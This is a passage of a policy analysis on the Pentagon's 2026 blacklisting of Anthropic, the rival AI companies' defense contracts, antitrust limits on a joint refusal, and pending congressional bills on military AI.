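The other explanation is that the Pentagon wanted to set a precedent. The evidence is unusually direct, though it comes from a single anonymous official, who acknowledged that the fight was useful for setting the tone with the other three companies. The remark fits the Pentagon's behavior. If officials had cared only about using Claude, they could have accepted two exceptions covering things they said they didn't plan to do. But they were about to negotiate with three more suppliers, which gave them a reason to make an example of Anthropic. The California court's finding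 of unlawful retaliation suggests that officials also wanted to punish Anthropic for criticizing them, a motive the model leaves out.

### The May agreements

DW reported that the companies in the Pentagon's 1 May announcement agreed to supply their technology for "lawful operational use". The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's grades for classified systems. The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon's terms* read the announcement as a message that a company that limits military use "will be replaced by one that does not". That overstates it a little, because OpenAI was one of the companies, and its contract contains limits.

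The Pentagon also had a narrower choice of models than the list suggests. Of the eight companies, only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, were obvious substitutes for Anthropic. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle matter to the military mainly as cloud providers, and NVIDIA is best known for its chips. Reflection, a startup, had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote to Hegseth in July, and she asked him why the Pentagon had chosen it.

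Reflection could still matter a great deal. According to DW, it makes open-source AI, which generally means models that a customer can download, run on its own machines and modify. The maker can't see or block requests, and the customer can retrain the model to refuse less. A license could forbid certain uses, but the maker would be unlikely to discover a violation. If an open model became good enough for classified work, the Pentagon could use it without restriction and without any company's continuing cooperation, and a common minimum among the other suppliers would achieve very little.

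Defense officials hoped the May deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations about lawful use, according to the Miami Herald. Warren concluded from similar reporting that the Pentagon was using its talks with other suppliers to pressure Anthropic. The Pentagon said its purpose was to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on one company. According to Vincent, Emil Michael told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because that model might have fallen behind its competitors.

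Michael's reason is a good one, because any sensible military would want more than one supplier. But it doesn't conflict with the officials' hope, since each additional supplier makes the others easier to replace, whatever the buyer's motive. NSPM-11 has since made using multiple suppliers general policy. Nguyen describes its rapid addition of rival companies as a way to stop any one of them from becoming a "choke point", which would leave each company unable to insist on much alone.

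Anthropic has not publicly given way. On the day of the designation it said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. Insiders quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) expected a lasting blacklisting to cost the company tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years, far more than the $200 million ceiling on its original award. But The Next Web put Anthropic's value at $900 billion in May, so the company could afford to hold out. A smaller supplier might reasonably decide that it couldn't, and deterring such suppliers may have been the more important effect of the designation.

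### The replacement of Claude

Contractors were the first to respond to the ban. Within days, the investment firm J2 Ventures said that 10 of its companies had stopped using Claude for defense work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Most of these companies held large defense contracts, and they interpreted the new requirements strictly.

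The government itself took much longer. The News reported that Claude was still in use on classified networks at the beginning of May. By then, relations seemed to be improving. Amodei had visited the White House, and Trump had said the administration would get along with Anthropic "just fine". Axios wrote in late April that efforts were under way to give the wider government access to the company's models.

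On 23 June, almost four months after Trump's order, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the NSA, the country's main electronic spying agency, had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. The agency had therefore been using this new model well into the phase-out, and the word "parts" suggests that some of its staff kept access. The NSA would have had little reason to wait if it could easily have used something else.

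On 10 September Michael said that "about 90%" of the transition was complete. He said the Pentagon had moved all the work on Maven and Palantir's software months earlier and would finish the rest by the end of the month. Trump's six-month deadline had passed on 27 August, so the move was slightly late. Michael didn't specify whether he was counting users, systems or something else, and he had an interest in making the change look easy while a court was still considering the designation. No one appears to have publicly confirmed since then that the last tenth has moved.

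Even if the true figure was somewhat lower, the Pentagon showed that it could replace the only model on its classified networks in a little over half a year by using other companies' models. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all kept Anthropic's limits, the Pentagon could have changed supplier but would still have faced the same limits on surveillance and weapons.

### Whether the rivals undercut Anthropic

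The case against OpenAI depends mostly on timing. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the blacklisting and secured what Scientific American called "the contract its rival had just lost". Google didn't sign until the end of April, so if OpenAI had refused, the Pentagon would have entered March with a six-month deadline and, apart from Claude, only Grok, which government testers had repeatedly criticized. That situation would have resembled the third row of the table, in which the only rival without limits is too weak to be worth switching to. Michael was still telling Amodei on 4 March that they were "very close", so a settlement that kept some version of both limits was at least possible.

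OpenAI can point out that it opposed the designation, asked the government to try to resolve things with Anthropic, and asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. It also wrote that it hoped Anthropic "and more labs" would consider the deal. These requests are good evidence that OpenAI didn't want Anthropic driven out, but weaker evidence that it protected a common minimum, because its published account doesn't show that it made any of them a condition of signing.

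Another weakness of the request for equal terms is that offering OpenAI's protections to every company doesn't oblige any of them to accept. A supplier that wanted to please the Pentagon could decline the protections and sign something looser. To create a minimum, OpenAI would have needed the Pentagon to promise not to accept looser terms from anyone else, and the Pentagon had no obvious reason to agree.

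It is also unclear whether the Pentagon ever offered OpenAI's terms to the other companies. Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight companies had identical terms, and whether the department had offered any of them terms it had withheld from Anthropic. She asked for answers by 20 July, but none appear to be public. Google bears most of the responsibility if it was offered OpenAI's terms and chose looser ones, but if the Pentagon never offered them, it ignored OpenAI's request.

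OpenAI's better defense is the language it added on 2 March. Scientific American describes this as "the very surveillance guardrails that Anthropic advocated", which is roughly right for purchased data. The Pentagon apparently accepted a limit beyond the law from OpenAI within days of blacklisting Anthropic for insisting on one. Other suppliers could have cited this and asked for the same. In that narrow sense, OpenAI improved the terms a determined company could hope to get, though only after public criticism had made its original text embarrassing.

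The Pentagon might also have refused Anthropic whatever its rivals did. Hegseth issued his ultimatum before OpenAI had signed anything. In late March, a source familiar with his thinking told Axios that unless Anthropic agreed to any lawful use, "there isn't anything to talk about". But OpenAI's contract met that demand and still contained the March addition, which suggests that Hegseth cared about the form of the agreement as well as its effect. OpenAI accepted lawful use as the rule and presented its surveillance limit as consistent with the law, whereas Anthropic openly asked for exceptions. It isn't public whether Anthropic could have had OpenAI's final terms in late March, although sources on both sides told Axios there was still a path to a deal.

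OpenAI's signature probably made it easier for the Pentagon to break with Anthropic, but the order of events makes it unlikely that the signature caused the break. The Pentagon's own officials expected the step it had threatened to be very disruptive, and the arrival of a second strong model within hours removed most of the pressure to reconsider. OpenAI's managers knew about the threat when they negotiated. They may have sincerely wanted to calm the dispute, as they said, but a deal that reassured the Pentagon also weakened Anthropic's bargaining position.

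### Google's later terms

Reports suggest that OpenAI's agreement did not set a new minimum, because Google's agreement two months later did not match it. Axios called Google's contract more permissive, mainly because it requires Google to help adjust its safety settings. Turner wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". There is also no sign that Google obtained anything like OpenAI's ban on tracking Americans through purchased data.

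As written, Google's reported sentence on weapons is better than OpenAI's. But Turner believes it isn't binding, in which case it would have little effect.

The terms did not weaken steadily from one company to the next. xAI signed first, when the Pentagon needed a second supplier most, and has shown no limits. The bargaining model could explain why Google accepted less than OpenAI, because the Pentagon needed Google in April less than it had needed OpenAI in February, but it does not explain xAI's terms. The companies' own preferences therefore probably mattered at least as much as their bargaining power. OpenAI also improved its text under intense public pressure, which Google never faced.

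The differences between the contracts now matter less than they seem to, because the Pentagon can choose a supplier for each task. If OpenAI's contract prevents a command from using ChatGPT to profile a million Americans, but the government's lawyers consider the work legal, the same analyst could apparently produce the profiles with Grok instead.

The loosest contract that comes with an adequate model sets the effective limit on classified work. Before February, that was Anthropic's contract, because it was the only one. The limit on surveillance has clearly weakened since then. The limit on weapons has weakened too, though with less immediate effect, because that dispute was mostly about future uses. A strict contract still has some value, since it may slow a project down, force an official to ask why a particular model is unavailable, or leave the military with a poorer tool.

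### Whether the companies could act together

Staff at Google and OpenAI had asked their leaders to refuse together. A formal agreement to do so might have broken antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact among competitors to sell only on certain conditions can count as one.

Two Supreme Court cases show the antitrust risk. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), private lawyers in Washington, D.C., jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city government paid them more. They argued that better pay would mean better representation, but the Court held that the boycott was illegal price-fixing. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, which wanted them to check claims. The dentists said they were protecting patients from bad decisions.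 The Court examined the agreement's effects, rejected that defense and ruled against them. The second case is the closer comparison, because the dentists withheld something their customers wanted and cited quality and safety as the reason.

AI companies would have better arguments than either group. They wouldn't be asking for more money, and a ban on two uses would leave the Pentagon free to buy AI for any other use. A court would probably weigh the effects of their agreement instead of condemning it automatically. But a cautious lawyer would still have advised against signing a pact, because the government is both the customer and the enforcer of the antitrust laws, and in February it had just shown how it treats a supplier that refuses.

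Antitrust law doesn't explain why each company signed, however. It prohibits agreements between companies, so OpenAI and Google could each have refused independently, even knowing that the other was likely to refuse too. Each could also have insisted on the right to publish its exact contract terms as a condition of signing. The Supreme Court has long protected companies' right to lobby Congress together for a law. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also gives companies an antitrust defense for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors. Companies could use that defense for a common standard only if the Pentagon wanted one.

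The Pentagon did promise a forum where such a standard might emerge. On 2 March, OpenAI announced that the department planned a working group of leaders from the AI labs and cloud providers, and its own policy and operational staff. OpenAI expected the group to discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. There appears to be no public record that it has met. OpenAI described it as a place for "ongoing dialogue", which falls well short of writing contract terms, and didn't say whether Anthropic would be included. The group could be useful without formal power if it let the companies compare their terms. The Pentagon has little reason to encourage that, since it bargains better when suppliers don't know each other's terms.

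### Limits set by Congress

A statute would avoid these difficulties, because the Pentagon can't escape a law by changing supplier. OpenAI, Google and xAI all permit only lawful uses, a term that gives the government much freedom while the law sets few limits. A new prohibition would immediately narrow what each company allows, and none would have to renegotiate or risk losing business to the others.

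Axios reported in late April that Congress was far from passing any limits on military AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was then promoting a "five-second rule" for human control of AI weapons, arguing that an operator without a few seconds to think becomes a rubber stamp. Under the rule, an officer who now approves 300 targets in ten minutes would need 25 minutes. That is a modest improvement, though five seconds is still too short to examine the evidence for a strike. The rule does set a specific number, which neither the Pentagon's directive nor OpenAI's published contract language does.

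In June several Democrats introduced bills. The most important came from Jack Reed and Chris Coons, senior members of the Senate committees that oversee defense policy and spending. Republicans on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted its text into their draft of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, according to the Arms Control Association. The draft also included large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's contribution as an effort to keep lethal force under human authority.

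Besides its rules on supervising weapons and keeping records, the draft would write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by changing its own policy. It would also set up a database of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It doesn't include the ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

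These rules would create a minimum of a kind, but it would differ from Anthropic's. They regulate autonomous weapons without banning them, so a supplier could meet every requirement and still put its model in a weapon that picks its own targets. They also keep the standard of "appropriate" human judgment and rely on testing by a Pentagon office whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds.

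The draft is weaker on domestic surveillance, which the Arms Control Association says it addresses less specifically than the other Democratic proposals do. This is unfortunate, because the companies' contracts differ most on surveillance and existing law permits the most there. A rule barring the military from using AI to profile Americans from purchased data without a court order would settle most of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and would apply to Grok as much as to ChatGPT.

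The final law may be weaker than the Senate draft. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees efforts in both chambers to check the Pentagon's power over policy, but finds the House friendlier to industry and the Senate sometimes more rigid. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's was still the committee's text. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include strong limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

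The new Congress may be more willing to set stricter limits. Democrats, who made most of the stricter proposals, won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, so getting answers to Warren's questions about the contracts may no longer depend on Hegseth's willingness to reply to letters. Lawmakers could use the contracts to establish which limits, if any, all eight companies share, while keeping the text classified.

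Passing a strict law will be harder. President Trump can veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. The annual defense bill gives lawmakers their best chance, because it usually passes with votes from both parties. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days. Horowitz also points to a growing concern that parts of the administration may not feel bound by the rules Congress sets. The government would also be the first to interpret any new law, as it is with existing ones.
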